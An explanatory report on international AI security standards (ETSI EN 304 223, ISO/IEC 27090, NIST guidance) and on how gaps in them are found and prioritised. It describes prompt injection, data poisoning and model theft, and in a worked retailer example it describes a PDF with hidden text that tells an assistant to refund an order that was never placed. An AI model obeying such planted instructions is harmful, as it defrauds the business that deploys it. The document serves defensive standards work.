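# Gaps in international standards for AI security and how standardisation priorities are set

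## What AI security standards are and who writes them

AI security standards are agreed documents that set out how to protect artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack, theft and tampering. Developers use them as a list of precautions to build in, and buyers and regulators use them to judge whether a developer has done enough. The field is young, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted its European standard of baseline security requirements for AI only in December 2025. Many of the documents that engineers work from are government guidance or company rules rather than formal standards, and they differ from standards in who had a say in them and who has to follow them.

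### Standards, laws, codes and company rules

The usual definition of a standard comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, and national bodies repeat it. In the version from HZN, Croatia's national body, a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus means the absence of sustained opposition and does not require unanimity. A standards body is an organisation that develops and publishes such documents, and a company's own rules are not a standard without a recognised body's approval. The standardisation regulation of the European Union (2024) has a similar definition but adds that compliance is not compulsory.

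HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* uses "normative document" as an umbrella term for standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations. Laws and regulations differ from the rest because everyone within their scope has to obey them. In Europe, a law often sets an essential requirement in general terms and a standard supplies the technical detail. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, works this way. In August 2026 ETSI began approving 17 standards to support the Act (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The first European standard to support it was published on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer may show compliance with the law by other means, usually with more work, so Poireault's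 description of the 17 as standards that vendors will have to meet is common shorthand but a little too strong.

A code of practice gives practical recommendations, and a government or an industry can issue one without the consensus that a standard needs. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, although it uses "shall" dozens of times. It defines "shall" as a requirement of the code and "should" as a recommendation, so an organisation that ignores a "shall" breaks no law but cannot claim to follow the code. Before publishing it, the government held a call for views from May to August 2024, in which 80% of respondents endorsed its plan to write a code and base an ETSI standard on it.

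In September 2026 Microsoft outlined rules for its own models on human control, harmful content and responsible use (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*). These rules bind only Microsoft, which can change them at any time. Later that month several large AI companies pledged in the United States to develop voluntary safety standards, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Giganten verpflichten sich zu freiwilligen Sicherheitsstandards* (2026). The agreement provides for independent auditors and for measures to stop AI systems from reaching technical infrastructure in unintended ways. What the companies write will become a formal standard only if a recognised body adopts it, but it could still be useful without that. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) acknowledges that private standards may be perfectly valid for their purpose, even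 though their owners do not follow the disciplines of formal international standardisation.

A voluntary framework is looser still, grouping good practice under headings and letting each user decide how much to adopt. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023.

### What AI security covers

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data, models and infrastructure from deliberate attack. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, treats it as a subset of cybersecurity, and much ordinary cybersecurity practice applies to it. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow argued in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, that software security measures can protect AI too because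 AI is in essence software. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program and can usually trace a flaw to particular lines of code and repair them. A machine-learning model instead gets its behaviour from training data, often more than anyone could check by hand. An attacker who alters that data or chooses an input cleverly can change the model's output without touching the code. Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, and developers find it hard to predict when, so an attack can pass for an ordinary error. *Towards Secure AI* (2024), from the British security research centre CETaS, similarly argued that updates to existing cybersecurity standards could resolve many of the problems, but that the security of AI supply chains and the threats around generative AI were new and changing fast.

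Five attacks come up again and again in the standards and guidance:

- In data poisoning, an attacker puts malicious data into a training set to damage or change the model's behaviour.
- In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the system carries them out.
- An attacker can craft an input to mislead a model, for instance by changing a few pixels of an image so that the model misidentifies what it shows.
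- In model theft, an attacker copies the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) or sends it enough queries to build an imitation.
- In extraction of training data, an attacker uses the model's answers to work out private information from the data behind it.

The vocabulary is not yet settled, even within a single standard. ETSI defines an "adversarial attack" as the use of specially crafted inputs, but counts data poisoning as one, although poisoning happens before the model receives any input from a user. It uses "model inversion" to mean inferring sensitive training data from outputs. The introduction to ETSI's EN 304 223 lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software, but the standard's list of definitions omits it.

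Definitions of AI security also differ in scope. Bezombes and colleagues distinguish a narrow sense of AI cybersecurity, which is protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its data, from a broad sense that adds data quality, human oversight, accuracy, explainability and other features of trustworthy AI. The two overlap in practice. Someone who oversees an AI system to catch its mistakes may also be the first to notice an attack, and records of where data came from help with both quality control and finding poisoned files. Security requirements therefore often appear in standards with "trustworthiness" or "risk management" in the title. Criminals' use of AI to attack other systems and defenders' use of it to protect them are separate subjects.

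### The main bodies and their members

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country, normally the national standards body. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which deals with electrical and electronic technology, has a similar structure. Each country takes part through a National Committee and has one vote, according to Digital Watch's *International Electrotechnical Commission*. The two organisations publish their information technology standards jointly under the prefix "ISO/IEC". A company that wants to change an ISO or IEC draft has to work through its national body, where competitors, universities and government departments may want a different national position.

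At ETSI, by contrast, a company can join in its own name. ETSI's *About us* lists over 950 member organisations in more than 60 countries, so its membership extends beyond Europe even though its name and legal role are European. ETSI (2026), in its announcement of EN 304 223, said its members include large and small companies, research institutions, universities, governments and public organisations. ETSI (2025), in a report to the European Commission, named four organisations that are full members at a reduced contribution of 2,100 euros. They represent consumers, environmental interests, trade unions and small businesses, and they can vote, propose new projects, stand for office and attend every technical group. However, they are only four of more than 950 members, and the right to attend is less useful to them if they cannot spare the staff.

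CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, work so closely together that they are usually written as CEN-CENELEC. Their members are the national standards bodies and national electrotechnical committees of European countries (ANSI, *About the European Standards Organizations*, 2013). Under two cooperation agreements, CEN can adopt ISO standards and CENELEC can adopt IEC standards, so one text may carry an international, a European and a national number. The EU officially recognises only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as European standards organisations, and the European Commission asks these three for standards to support its laws.

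ITU-T is the standardisation arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Its members are states, although companies and universities can join its technical work. It calls its standards "Recommendations". Several of these bodies have committees working on AI security at the same time.

Unlike these bodies, NIST is a US government agency, with no member countries or companies to approve its texts. Its guidance is national, but people use it far outside the United States. ETSI included three NIST documents in the reference list of EN 304 223, among them a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the UK government referred readers of its code to an appendix of NIST's framework for further examples of risks specific to AI. NIST's influence here is informal, since ETSI lists its texts as helpful reading and a company can conform to EN 304 223 without consulting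 them.

### Grades of document

Standards bodies publish several grades of document, with covers that look much alike. A document's grade depends on how much agreement was needed to publish it and whether it contains requirements. Standards also differ in purpose, such as defining terms or setting out test methods. The table shows the grades that readers of AI security documents will meet most often, based on ISO's descriptions of its own publications and ETSI's *Standards, Specifications and Reports*.

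| Grade | What it is for | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| International standard | Rules, guidelines or characteristics with international agreement behind them | Voluntary, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory |
| European standard (EN) | European needs, or a request from the European Commission | Voluntary for companies, but national bodies have to adopt it |
| Technical specification (TS) | Requirements that users need quickly, or on which full agreement is not yet possible | Voluntary, with no duty on national bodies to adopt it |
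| Technical report (TR) | Explanation, survey data, the state of the art | Information only, with no requirements to meet |

Other labels are less common. ISO publishes Publicly Available Specifications to meet urgent market needs. They last six years at most, after which ISO converts them into standards or withdraws them. ETSI's industry specification groups, which are open to non-members, write Group Reports. These contain information but no requirements.

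ETSI's baseline requirements have passed through several of these stages. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development, which 19 international partners endorsed. In January 2025 the UK government based its code of practice on them and offered the text to ETSI. ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April and adopted a European standard under the same title in December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the European standard to both the guidelines and the code. The code and the European standard have the same 13 principles under the same headings.

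So promotion to a higher grade added little new text, but it required national standards bodies to publish or endorse EN 304 223 as a national standard, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard, by 30 September 2026. Slovenia's edition of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) came out early, in January 2026, with a text identical to the original. None of this obliges a Slovenian software company to follow the standard, but the company no longer has a conflicting national standard to choose instead.

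Standards put pressure on companies when others refer to them. A customer can write one into a contract, which makes it binding on the supplier. Harmonised standards have a stronger link to the law. These are European standards that one of the three recognised organisations writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A company may choose another route, but it must then prove compliance without that presumption.

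Announcements can blur a document's grade, so the grade is worth checking before relying on the document. In January 2026 ETSI said that a forthcoming technical report on generative AI, TR 104 159, would provide "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. But ETSI describes technical reports as containing explanatory material, so a supplier could not properly claim to conform to TR 104 159 as it could to EN 304 223, however firm the report's wording.

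### What a missing standard costs

A gap in standards is a need that no standard covers, or one for which the existing standard is too general to apply or check. Suppose a hospital is buying software that reads X-rays and wants to know how well it withstands images that an attacker has altered. Bezombes and colleagues found in 2023 that existing standards did not seem to cover metrics for robustness, meaning agreed ways to measure how well a system holds up under such conditions. Without a common measure, two suppliers can each design their own test, pass it and advertise a robust product. The hospital cannot compare the results and may well choose on price.

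The more careful supplier also loses, because it has spent money on security that it cannot demonstrate, and the next hospital will send it a different questionnaire. A regulator can require a product to be "robust" but has no agreed way to tell whether it is. Bezombes and colleagues also found a lack of standards for the skills and tools of people who carry out conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product, system or organisation meets a standard. Two assessors could examine the same X-ray software and disagree, and the supplier would have little ground to challenge either.

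Standards bodies should not necessarily fill every gap at once, because parts of AI security are still being researched. Bezombes and colleagues cautioned that these parts may not be mature enough to standardise fully. If a committee adopted a weak test for altered images today, suppliers would build their products to pass it, and the hospital would learn very little from the certificate about how well a product could resist a determined attacker.

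## What the published AI security standards require

EN 304 223, the baseline standard ETSI adopted in December 2025, sets security requirements specifically for AI systems. The requirements fill only six pages. Documents from ISO/IEC and NIST cover security management and attacks at greater length, and a firm may well use several of them at once.

### The 13 principles of EN 304 223

The ETSI standard divides the life of an AI system into five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The phases contain 13 principles, which are split into 72 numbered provisions, most of them a sentence or two long. ETSI (2025) also counted 72 provisions in the earlier technical specification and called them "trackable principles". As in the UK code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

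Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should". The proportion varies considerably between principles.

| Phase | Principle | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
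| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
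| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

In the design phase, organisations have to give staff AI security training that suits their jobs. Before deciding to create a system, they have to write down the problem they want to solve, the security risks and how they plan to reduce them. Developers have to keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts. Developers and operators also have to analyse threats, and ETSI recommends including data poisoning, training data extraction and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model can do more than the system needs, such as interpreting images when the system handles only text, developers have to manage the extra risk.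 Human oversight is mostly a recommendation, but an organisation that relies on it for protection has to build and maintain technical measures to support it.

The development phase has the most provisions. Organisations must keep an inventory of their AI assets and the connections between them, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and write and test an incident plan. Developers must keep non-public training data inside their training and development environments. If they let customers use a model through a programming interface (API), they must add controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on the number of queries.

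The supply-chain principle requires an operator that chooses a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add protections and share the documentation with end-users. Developers who train on public data must record where it came from, because poisoning tends to be discovered only after training, if at all. ETSI recommends, but does not require, recording the web address and date of each page, which would let developers check whether a reported poisoning had reached their own data.

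Once a system is in use, its operator has to tell people how it will use and store their data, explain the system's limitations and pass on security updates. Organisations that retire a model have to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

The standards contain fewer firm requirements for examining how a system behaves. Developers must test what they release and operators must test before deployment, but both are only advised to use "independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". Developers are also advised, but not required, to treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs for signs of an attack is only recommended, so a company could meet the logging requirement without looking at its logs until something went wrong.

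Some provisions are also easier to check than others. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, the British civil servant Issy Hall wrote that the standard turns principles into "clear, testable requirements" that buyers can cite in procurement. That is a fair description of some provisions, such as the one requiring a company to publish a vulnerability policy, which an assessor can check at once. The provision that AI systems be able to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure" is much harder to test, because ETSI does not specify how strong an attack or how often the system may fail, and agreed tests are largely missing. Developers must also give "proportionate" protection to training data and weights that may be confidential, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about what counts as proportionate.

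Some of this looseness is deliberate. ETSI has operators weigh cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls, and it accepts that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even with controls in place. A small charity and a bank can therefore both use the standard. But a buyer whose supplier conforms to EN 304 223 still has to ask which controls the supplier chose.

### Who has to meet them

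ETSI places the duties on three groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system, system operators deploy or maintain one, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data it uses. One organisation can hold several roles, so a firm that makes a model and deploys it in its own business is both a developer and a system operator. The standard does not cover academics who build systems only for research and will not deploy them.

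The provisions mainly aim to inform and protect end-users and "affected entities", but one requires everyone, including end-users, to protect sensitive data such as training and test data. ETSI counts both employees and consumers as end-users, and this duty makes far more sense for employees.

EN 304 223 requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell end-users. Developers must also issue security patches where possible, and operators must deliver them. Security downstream depends on upstream providers, for whom the standard is also voluntary. A firm that works with an outside provider must investigate it, but only "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard.

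The ETSI roles do not correspond exactly to those in the EU's AI Act, so a firm cannot work out its legal position from its ETSI role alone. A developer can be a "provider" under the Act and an operator can be a "deployer", but an operator that changes the system can also become a provider.

### The companions to EN 304 223

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered TR 104 128, takes the provisions one by one and lists related threats, example measures and further reading. It follows four scenarios:

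- An organisation builds a chatbot on a model that it reaches through an outside provider's API.
- A software company trains an openly available model further to detect fraud.
- A technology company develops a large model and sells access to it.
- A small organisation develops a specialised language model and releases it openly.

ETSI published the guide in May 2025 to accompany the technical specification, before the European standard existed, but the provision numbers still match.

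ETSI's guide is more concrete than the standard, EN 304 223. In the guide's chatbot scenario, the organisation patches critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30, and gives users at least a month's notice of a new model. However, these figures are examples. The standard sets no deadline for patches, so a firm that took three weeks to fix a critical flaw could still conform. The guide does not cover how to verify conformity.

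ETSI cites TS 104 216 in the European standard, EN 304 223, as guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard's provisions. techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development in January 2026, and it seems not to have been published by December. Without it, a firm can declare that it conforms to EN 304 223, but whoever checks the claim has to devise their own procedure.

ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (TR 104 159, January 2026) covers topics from copyright and deepfakes to spam, false information and malicious code, and surveys laws and voluntary codes in countries including Australia and the United States. It describes direct and indirect prompt injection and deliberate data poisoning, but much of the rest concerns harm that people do with AI rather than attacks on AI systems. Like other technical reports, it contains no requirements, and the list of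 verb forms at the front omits "shall".

A newer document, ETSI's technical specification *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (May 2026), does set requirements, but only for the computing platforms that AI runs on.

### Management systems and the ISO/IEC guide to attacks

ISO/IEC 27001 is a general standard for managing information security that organisations used long before they had AI systems. It specifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks through which an organisation decides what to protect and how. Under the 2022 edition, the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to reduce them, compares its choice with a reference list of 93 controls and explains in writing any it has left out. Outside bodies can certify the management system. A certificate is evidence that the organisation manages security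 in an orderly way, but the auditor may not have tested its AI model against attacks.

ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an online summary, it has 38 controls on areas such as data governance, bias and third-party management. Organisations can be certified to it, and because it shares a structure with 27001, they can run the two as one system. It leaves technical security controls to 27001, so a 42001 certificate alone is rather weak evidence that an AI system is secure. A buyer who cares about security should also ask for the 27001 certificate and check that its scope includes the AI system.

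Unlike the two management standards, ISO/IEC 27090 explains in some detail how an attacker might poison a dataset or steal a model. This international standard, published on 14 October 2026, covers security threats and compromises specific to AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2026). It gives guidance, so it is more useful to an engineer deciding what to guard against than to a buyer who wants a certificate.

*ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), by the security consultancy IsecT, summarises the standard of that name. The standard took four years to write and covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning, misleading inputs, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, how it could affect the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk. Others cover federated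 learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data, and AI versions of conventional attacks.

IsecT criticised the standard for focusing on capable outside attackers and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. Leaving out accidents is defensible in a document about attacks, but neglecting insiders is harder to defend, since an employee who copies a model's weights is also attacking the company. IsecT also questioned the emphasis on detection, because general-purpose controls can work against attacks that nobody has noticed. For example, an AI assistant without access to payroll records cannot leak them, even if nobody notices the attempt.

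### NIST's taxonomy, overlays and profile

NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and describes defences and their limits. It treats predictive and generative AI separately. For generative AI, it distinguishes between attacks that a user types into a model and instructions planted in material that the model later processes. NIST issued a new edition in March 2025, but ETSI still cited the 2023 edition in December 2025. This does not affect what a firm has to do under EN 304 223, but the later edition is the better one to use when writing a test plan.

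NIST's control overlays are closer to a list of things to do. Each overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls written mainly for US federal agencies, and adapts them to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper proposing overlays for the use of generative AI, the use of predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development. An organisation that already uses SP 800-53 will probably find these overlays easier to adopt than a separate AI standard.

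The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general set of security goals, to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025. The draft covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for cyber defence and protection against attackers who use AI, so it is broader than EN 304 223. It is also less specific about who must do what, because the framework describes outcomes and leaves each organisation to decide how to achieve them.

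### A customer-service assistant

Suppose an online kitchen appliance retailer wants an AI assistant on its website. The retailer pays an outside provider for access to a language model and writes the surrounding software itself. The assistant will read customers' messages and attachments and look up their orders, and the sales team also wants it to issue refunds.

Under EN 304 223, the retailer is a developer because it creates the system, and an operator because it runs the system. It is probably also the data custodian for its order records. The model provider is also a developer, and only the provider can carry out some duties, such as documenting the data used to train the model.

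Before it signs a contract, the retailer has to set out in writing what the assistant is for and what could go wrong. In its guide, ETSI suggests considering whether a simpler tool would do for a simple task. An ordinary web page might be enough for order tracking. The retailer also has to investigate the provider, and the guide advises asking for evidence that the provider follows ETSI's requirements. In one example, developers change providers because the old one refused to include contract terms on encryption, data isolation, limited logging and a ban on retraining with customer data. A small retailer may have little power to negotiate such terms, but it can still choose between providers.

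Refunds are the riskiest part of the plan. An attacker could upload a PDF that looks like a receipt but contains hidden text telling the assistant to refund an order that was never placed. ETSI requires the retailer to assess the risk of each permission and grant only those "required for functionality". This rules out access to payroll records, but it allows access to refunds if the retailer has made them one of the assistant's functions. ETSI gives more help in its guide, where it recommends listing every connection to another system, with its permissions, and asking a security specialist what harm the assistant could do with them. It also recommends testing for instructions hidden in uploaded PDFs.

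Before launch, the retailer has to test the assistant, with the provider's support, and prepare an incident plan. The guide's suggestions for an outage include a backup model from another provider or, failing that, scripted replies. The retailer has to tell customers how it will use their data, where the assistant tends to fail and which security threats remain unresolved. It also has to tell them before it changes the model, so the provider has to warn the retailer first.

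Under ISO/IEC 27001, the retailer would also include the assistant and its provider in its regular risk assessments and decide, for instance, who may change the assistant's instructions. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it would assign responsibility for the assistant and consider its effects on customers, such as wrongly refusing them refunds. The engineers could use the guidance on prompt injection in ISO/IEC 27090 to choose defences, and NIST's taxonomy to check that their tests include hidden instructions as well as hostile messages. NIST's proposed overlay for the use of generative AI fits this case best. Under the Cyber AI Profile, the retailer would also consider the risk of criminals using AI to write convincing emails to its staff.

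None of these documents specifies how large a refund the assistant may issue without a person's approval, or how many hidden instructions may get through in testing before the retailer postpones the launch. The retailer also has to decide whether to pay for independent testers, how much evidence to accept from the provider and when to switch the assistant off. Risk depends on how a tool is used. ETSI, for example, rates the risk of indirect prompt injection as high in a recruitment tool and low in one that summarises internal documents, but it gives no rating for refunds. One retailer might cap automatic refunds at 20 euros and send larger ones to an employee, while a competitor allows 500 euros with no review. If both had assessed the risk, tested the assistant and recorded their reasons, both could plausibly claim to conform to EN 304 223.

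## How experts find gaps and sort them by type of standard

Some experts would call the lack of a refund limit in EN 304 223 a gap, while others would leave the limit to the retailer. They can hardly settle this without knowing which type of standard they mean. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), people seem to agree that standards are important for the safety of the most advanced AI, but they often don't make clear what they mean by a standard or which type they need.

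### Five types of standard

Standards fall into five types according to their purpose.

| Type | Purpose | Example in AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Fixes terms, concepts and classifications | A definition of data poisoning that every committee uses |
| Process | Sets out what an organisation must do | ETSI's requirement to keep an inventory of AI assets |
| Measurement | Sets out how to test or measure a property | The ISO/IEC 24029 documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks |
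| Performance | Sets the level that a product or system must reach | A maximum share of hidden instructions that an assistant may obey in a test |
| Interface | Lets separate systems work together | A shared format for an AI bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system |

The type of standard matters because each type needs different people and evidence. A committee can write a definition largely by discussion, as long as both security specialists and machine-learning engineers take part. The evidence for a definition is mostly how people already use the term. A process standard needs people who have carried out the process and can report whether it was practical and whether it stopped any attacks. For an interface standard, engineers from competing suppliers must agree on a format, and the best evidence is two independent products that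 can read each other's files.

A test is harder to write because researchers have to run it on the same system in several laboratories and get similar results. They also have to show that systems with good scores resist attacks that the test doesn't include.

Research alone cannot set a pass mark, because someone has to decide how much failure is acceptable. Suppose 5% of hidden instructions get past an assistant's defences in a test. If an attacker can make 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That might be tolerable in an assistant that recommends products, but not in one that issues refunds. The people who would bear the losses and the firms that would pay for better defences should both have a say in where the pass mark is set.

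The types also depend on one another, because a pass mark is of little use without a test whose scope people agree on. For example, a laboratory that followed ETSI's broad use of "adversarial attack" might corrupt a model's training data, while another that used the term more narrowly would only alter the inputs. Both could report a score for resistance to adversarial attacks, but a buyer could not compare the scores.

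Many documents contain more than one type of standard. EN 304 223 has a list of definitions and many process requirements. Its provision that systems must withstand attacks reads like a performance requirement, but it specifies no level of performance and no test. Anyone looking for gaps therefore has to classify individual provisions as well as whole documents.

### The ITU's four categories

The four practical categories in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) follow a different logic, based mainly on who or what the standard applies to:

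- Management-system standards apply to organisations. The ITU's example is ISO/IEC 42001.
- Assessment and assurance standards apply to individual systems. They include ISO/IEC 42005, which has an eight-step method for assessing a system's impact, and ITU-T Y.3173, which has metrics for rating the "intelligence" of 5G networks.
- Conformity and audit standards support certification by outside bodies. ISO/IEC 42006 covers the competence of people who audit AI management systems, and ITU-T F.781.2 specifies test protocols and evidence thresholds for medical software that uses AI.
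- Technical implementation standards apply to the connections between systems. ITU-T Y.3172, for instance, defines data formats and control points for using machine learning in 5G networks.

The ITU also mentions practice guides, such as IEEE 7000, that help engineers to build ethical considerations into software.

Management-system standards are process standards, and the ITU's technical implementation category is close to the interface type. The other two categories mix several types. The ITU's assessment category includes both an eight-step assessment method, which is a process, and a metric, which is a measurement. The ITU's medical example combines a test with a threshold. A committee told only that "assessment standards" were missing would not know whether to recruit auditors, researchers or regulators. The ITU also has no category for definitions.

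The ITU's scheme is better at showing who lacks a standard. In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues reported a shortage of standards for assessors' skills. The shortage clearly belongs among the ITU's conformity standards but is easy to overlook among dozens of other process standards. ISO/IEC 42006 now fills part of this gap, but it covers people who audit management systems, and someone who can audit a company's procedures may not be able to test its model.

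### What ENISA and CETaS found in 2023 and 2024

In their 2023 study for ENISA, Bezombes and colleagues listed published and planned standards and compared them with three security objectives: confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (preventing tampering) and availability (keeping the system running). They then compared them with features of trustworthy AI and with the requirements in the draft AI Act. They concentrated on machine learning and on ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, whose standards could become harmonised standards. The European Commission, its Joint Research Centre and a group of outside experts commented on drafts of the study.

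The inventory was limited because Bezombes and colleagues found it almost impossible to obtain the text of many documents, especially drafts, and could judge their relevance and maturity only by title. They also cited a separate catalogue of more than 250 documents on AI standards, which they thought probably missed a lot.

They did not use the five types, but the gaps they found are fairly easy to sort.

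| Gap in 2023 | Type | What Bezombes and colleagues recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No shared definitions of AI and trustworthiness | Foundational | Common terminology and a classification of attacks |
| Too little guidance on applying software security standards to AI | Process | Specific technical guidance |
| Incomplete tracing of data and AI components | Process and interface | Coverage of their origin and history in standards |
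| Incomplete metrics and test procedures for machine learning | Measurement | Reliable metrics and testing procedures |
| No adequate standards for assessors' skills and tools | Process | Support for developing them |
| Immature defences against poisoning and misleading inputs | Measurement and performance | Research funding and systematic benchmarking |

Some of these gaps were much easier to fill than others. For instance, quality standards for ordinary software already covered data manipulation but did not mention data poisoning. A reader might not realise that the same precautions could help against both, and a short guidance document could explain this.

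Guidance could not solve everything, because companies comply with ISO/IEC 27001 as organisations, whereas choosing the right protection requires analysing the particular system. Bezombes and colleagues also described systems that keep learning from new data while in use. Attackers can easily poison such a system because its operator can hardly check the quality of incoming data in real time. The operator would need to continuously validate the data, monitor the system and reassess its risks. This was possible in principle, but how to do it in practice was still a research question, so a committee had little to put in a standard.

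They were less clear about tracing data. In one place they said that standards did not fully address it, and in another that standards and drafts covered it well but it remained "largely unaddressed in practice". If the second description was right, the problem was a lack of adoption, and another standard would not have helped much.

The study is also dated. Its table of AI-specific attacks includes poisoning, misleading inputs, model theft and denial of service, but omits prompt injection. Bezombes and colleagues had warned that some gaps would become apparent only as the technology advanced.

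In March 2024, CETaS judged that standards to protect AI from attack were still at an early stage. It favoured updating existing cybersecurity standards, and most of those updates would fall under process standards. Newer problems, such as supply chains, are harder to assign to one type, because a buyer checking a supplier's model may need a definition of its components, a format for listing them and a way to test them.

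CETaS also wanted future standards to offer specific ways to reduce risks as well as identify vulnerabilities. It recommended more research on attacks against AI for that purpose, and more government support for standards bodies. ETSI's publications up to early 2023 help to explain why CETaS asked for this. ETSI's group on securing AI had issued five reports, on subjects such as threats, hardware and the data supply chain. One dealt with mitigation, but all five were Group Reports, which contain no requirements. EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090 have since added requirements and guidance, so CETaS's description of the standards is partly out of date.

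### Searching catalogues and scanning the field

The number of documents has grown since 2024, and finding the relevant ones is now a task in itself. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) described how they did this for GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI that runs on local devices in safety-critical settings. They listed by hand every standard and draft from five committees: the ISO/IEC committees on AI and on information security, CEN-CENELEC's committee on AI, and ETSI's committees on securing AI and on testing methods. This gave 886 entries, which they cut down in stages.

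| Stage | Published | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list | 734 | 152 |
| Initial filtering | 179 | 77 |
| Screening by title | 152 | 37 |
| Check of scope | 28 | 19 |
| Final review | 28 | 4 |

The title screening used four themes: AI robustness, trustworthiness, cybersecurity of AI systems and reliability of safety-critical systems. The scope check then removed 124 of the 152 published standards whose titles had looked relevant. Titles are evidently a poor guide to scope, so any inventory may be unreliable if its compilers could not read the documents.

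The choice of committees also affected the result. The list left out CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity committee and ETSI's general cybersecurity committee, although Bezombes and colleagues had considered both committees' work relevant to AI. It also left out the ITU. Omitting the CEN-CENELEC committee may not matter much, because it mainly adopts texts from the ISO/IEC committee on information security, which was on the list.

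GuardAI looked for standards it could use and drafts it could still influence. It chose ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2 for closer study because they deal with the robustness of neural networks. A project on chatbots would probably have chosen others. To identify gaps, someone still has to list the project's needs and check each one against the 28 published standards. Even then, a need might have no match only because the search themes were too narrow.

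A landscape scan is broader and usually reports gaps directly. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) summarises one from ASCET, a programme that NIST set up with the standards body ASTM International to support private-sector work on international standards. The scan covered existing standards and strategic documents and found standards "lacking, insufficient, or fragmented" on bias, the origin and history of data, and how people interact with AI.

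The wording covers three different problems. A committee would write a new standard where one is lacking, revise one that is insufficient, and merge or coordinate standards that are fragmented. The scan was about AI in general, and of its three areas, the history of data is the most relevant to security because it helps to trace poisoning. Bezombes and colleagues had raised the same problem three years earlier, which is some evidence that it is real and persistent. But ANSI describes the scan as showing where standards work could do most for US leadership in AI, and a scan with a different aim might have led to different priorities.

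Research papers can reveal needs that catalogues of standards miss. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, commissioned by the UK government, searched databases by keyword, reviewed about 18,000 publications and analysed more than 415 of them thoroughly. The material included academic and industrial research, standards and regulations. A review like this can show that researchers have demonstrated an attack that no standard mentions, or that a proposed defence has too little evidence behind it to be standardised. It is less reliable for judging how important an attack is, because researchers may write most about attacks that are easy to reproduce in a laboratory.

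### Comparing components with security objectives

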